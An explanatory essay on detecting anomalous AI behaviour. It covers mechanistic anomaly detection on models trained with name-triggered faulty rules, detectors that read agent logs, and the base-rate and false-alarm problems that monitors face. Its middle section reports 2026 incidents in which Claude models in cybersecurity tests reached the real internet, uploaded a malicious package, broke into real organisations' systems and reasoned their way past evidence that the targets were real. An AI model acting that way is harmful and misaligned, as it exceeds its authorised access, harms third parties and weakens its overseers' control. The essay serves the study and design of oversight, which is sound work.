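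Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that explains both the picture and the weight, whether or not a trap was involved. A thief would have to fake each reading separately. Researchers could therefore accept any case in which the two readings have their usual shared cause. This might distinguish the trap from tampering, but only because someone chose sensors whose shared cause is what the owner cares about.

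### Alice, Bob and two language models

Researchers who test the idea usually replace explanations with something they can measure. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and by a faulty rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer.

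EleutherAI, a research group, built the first models of this kind in 2023. With those models, a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names that triggered Alice's method and 16 that triggered Bob's. The trusted cases were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with 12 other names of each type, so a good detector had to flag Bob's method without flagging new names or harder questions.

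Most of the scoring rules were old. Johnston and colleagues recorded the model's activations for the trusted cases, then scored each new case by its distance from a single Gaussian or by its local outlier factor (LOF). They also tried to capture how the model reached its answer by estimating how much its choice between "yes" and "no" depended on each of its parts. These estimates, called attributions, show which parts affect the answer, not just which are active.

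Using attributions instead of activations helped little. With LOF as the scoring rule, the average AUC on Mistral was 85.0% for attributions and 84.6% for activations. On Llama it was 73.0% for attributions and 76.2% for activations. An earlier EleutherAI report, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, also found that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that used only activations.

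The results varied much more between tasks. This table gives the average AUC across detectors for six tasks on which both models learned to use the two methods:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Subtraction | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| Multiplication | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Squaring | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 49.4% |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8% | 52.8% |

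The detectors worked well on arithmetic but were no better than guessing on sentiment, even though the models clearly behaved differently for Alice and Bob on both tasks. In the population task, the correct answer was accidentally "true" for the trusted questions and "false" for the test questions. The detectors handled this flaw on Mistral but failed on Llama. Someone who had tested only arithmetic, or only Mistral, would have expected much better results than a new task might give.

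On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, the Gaussian detector had an AUC of 82.8% on Mistral, compared with 79.0% where their answers differed. It could therefore flag a right answer that the model had reached by the wrong method, which might warn a developer before the method led to a mistake. But the detectors may not always have been responding to the method. On the modular addition task, Mistral hardly changed its behaviour between the two types of name, yet the average AUC was 87.8%, so the detectors must have been responding to something else, perhaps the names.

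Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes uses will probably need better methods and tests. Their models were small and the faulty rules were simple, so their results are limited evidence of how well the idea would work on a leading model in 2026.

### Finding anomalies in an agent's log

An AI agent's log records the steps it takes to carry out a task, including its use of tools such as a search engine or a database. An unusual sequence can consist of ordinary steps, so agent logs can contain collective anomalies, like the break-in in the 2009 survey's computer log.

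*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs. Some detectors look for explicit signals, such as an unusual order of steps or a loop that makes no progress. Others use a language model to compare the log with the task, because some behaviour is anomalous only relative to what the user wanted. Deleting 1,000 files is normal for an agent clearing a disk but not for one booking a flight.

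Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built TraceAegis, a detector that learns from normal logs. One of their test agents sends patients to hospital departments. TraceAegis first learns which tools the agent uses and in what order, then summarises the conditions for each action, such as knee pain for a referral to orthopaedics. It flags a new log if the order of steps is unfamiliar. If the order is familiar, a language model checks the conditions, so TraceAegis can also flag the agent for sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

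In its best result on the clinic agent, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of anomalies with a precision of 96.7%, so about 3% of its alarms were false. The same language model caught only 77.7% when it classified the logs without the learned rules. TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that testers at a technology company had planted in another agent's work. In one of these attacks, hidden instructions made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the results.

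These agents follow fairly fixed routines, so an unfamiliar order of steps is a useful warning. It would be less useful for a general-purpose agent that is given a new task every hour. TraceAegis also never discards a learned relationship between tools, so an unnoticed attack in the training logs could count as normal from then on.

Older detectors can fail if they ignore the order of steps. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) turned each step of an agent's plan into a list of numbers, averaged the lists and applied standard detectors. One bad step among ten good ones barely changes the average. Advani reports F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of anomalies caught and have a maximum of 1. The one-class support vector machine scored 0.55 and the isolation forest 0.53. Flagging every plan would have scored more than 0.6.

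Advani's own network reads the steps in order and checks whether the plan suits the task and whether the sequence makes sense. It scored 0.92 on anomalies a language model created by adding wrong steps to good plans. It also caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but these contained no normal plans, so its false alarm rate there is unknown. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of more than ten, which is a concern because agents now work on much longer tasks.

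The word "anomaly" doesn't always mean something unusual in this research. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of work on computer logs, defines log anomalies as "unexpected or undesired" behaviour, which covers both rare events and harmful ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name three kinds of anomaly in *TrajAD*: failing at the task, taking unnecessary steps, and carrying on when the task is finished or impossible. They trained a detector on more than 60,000 logs, half of them anomalous, and it caught about 82% of anomalies with a precision of about 83%. It identified the exact faulty step 54% of the time. The detector may be useful, but it depends on a list of bad behaviours. Unnecessary steps may also be very common, which would make them undesired but not unexpected.

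### The same command inside and outside a simulation

Incidents in 2026 show how hard it is to judge behaviour from a log. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company's September assessment added a fourth incident, and the four together involved seven test runs.

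In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where most Python software is distributed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

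The model had read that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a package that wasn't yet on PyPI, and Anthropic considers uploading the package a plausible intended solution to the exercise. The same command can therefore be expected behaviour in a simulation and part of a real intrusion outside it.

This makes the upload a contextual anomaly. A detector trained on earlier exercises would have treated attacks on fictional companies as normal, because its data would have contained many of them. It could have flagged the upload only if its data showed which systems were real, but the people running the tests believed that none were.

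Whether access is authorised seems a better context to record than whether the target is real or simulated, since a security team may have permission to attack a real company. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed part of that run in several versions. In the original version, the model went on to access the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

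The log of the Mythos 5 run contained evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic showed each result from the log separately to other copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described what it was seeing as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributes much of this gap to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue.

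It isn't clear that mechanistic anomaly detection would have helped. If the model believed the internet was a simulation, its internal process could have been the same as in a permitted exercise, and there would have been nothing unusual to flag. To look for hidden doubts, Anthropic used a tool that describes the model's activations in words. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to the environment as simulated, the descriptions contained signs that it was real. Anthropic considers this evidence weak, partly because the descriptions can include made-up details.

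### One real alarm in 1,100

Rarity causes the same problem here as in card fraud. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, and ten of those sessions are harmful. A detector that catches nine of the ten and has a false alarm rate of 1% will also flag about 10,000 harmless sessions, so only about one in 1,100 flagged sessions is harmful.

If the company's staff can review 200 sessions a day and choose them at random from the flags, they would find a harmful session once every five or six days. To review every flag, the company would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.02%. If the detector still caught nine harmful sessions a day, one flag in 22 would be real.

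A stricter threshold usually misses more harmful sessions, though. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful sessions follow Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, and the average harmful score is 3.6 higher. This detector has an AUC of 99.5% and catches nine of the ten harmful sessions when its false alarm rate is 1%. With a threshold that flags only 200 sessions a day, it catches about five.

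An agent's session also gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks each of 100 actions separately, with a 1% false alarm rate per action and independent errors, it will flag 63% of harmless sessions. To keep the false alarm rate per session at 0.02%, it could flag only about two harmless actions in a million.

To find further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents again, but no others as severe. If each of the seven runs corresponds to one transcript, about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts came from those runs.

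The errors are also hard to measure. A company has to test the detector on 50,000 harmless sessions to expect even ten false alarms at a rate of 0.02%. Large companies can do that easily, but estimating the miss rate requires examples of harmful sessions, which don't exist for a failure that hasn't happened yet.

### Anomalies, named behaviours or both?

The best argument for anomaly flags is that developers don't anticipate every bad behaviour. For example, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. Liu, Ruan and colleagues similarly argue that rules for agents take a lot of work to write and still leave gaps.

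However, the incidents weren't entirely new in kind, since Anthropic had already reported milder cases of both biased reasoning and recklessness. A broad rule, such as "don't attack systems that the operator hasn't authorised", would have covered all four incidents, even though nobody had foreseen how they would happen. A list of named behaviours can therefore cover some unforeseen incidents if its entries aren't too specific.

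Named behaviours also have a clear meaning. A reviewer who sees the flag "uploaded a package to a public site" knows what to check, whereas the flag "unusual activations" could mean almost anything. Developers can also create test cases for a named behaviour and measure how often it occurs. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise like the ones that had gone wrong and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against taking the exact rates too seriously, because the test is designed to provoke such behaviour, but the comparison is still useful.

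Naming a behaviour doesn't guarantee that a monitor will recognise it. Anthropic tested several existing monitors on the logs of the three incidents from its July report. One classifier, designed to block dangerous actions by coding agents, would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run, but only 7% in the third run. Classifiers for cyberattacks flagged more than 40% of the turns in every run, including many from before the models reached the internet, when they were still doing their assigned task. Anthropic doesn't use either kind in its cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much. They can recognise an attack but can't tell whether it is allowed, which a monitor for these tests needs to do.

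The two approaches can be combined to leave staff with fewer sessions to review. In the example with a million sessions, the anomaly detector could pass its 10,000 or so flags to a language model that has a written description of what the company cares about. If this second check dismissed 98% of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine harmful sessions, staff would have about 208 sessions to review, and one in 26 would be harmful. This may be optimistic, because the same unusual features that led the detector to flag a harmless session may also lead the language model to flag it.

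The second check would also dismiss some failures that its description doesn't cover, so the company could reserve some reviews, perhaps 50 of the 200, for the most anomalous sessions that match no named behaviour. When reviewers found a new kind of failure, they could add it to the list and create tests for it. If harmless behaviour kept causing alarms, they could add it to the trusted examples.

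The company would still not know how many harmful sessions both methods had missed. It could estimate this by reviewing sessions at random, but if ten sessions in a million were harmful, a random sample of 1,000 a day would include a harmful one only about once every 100 days.
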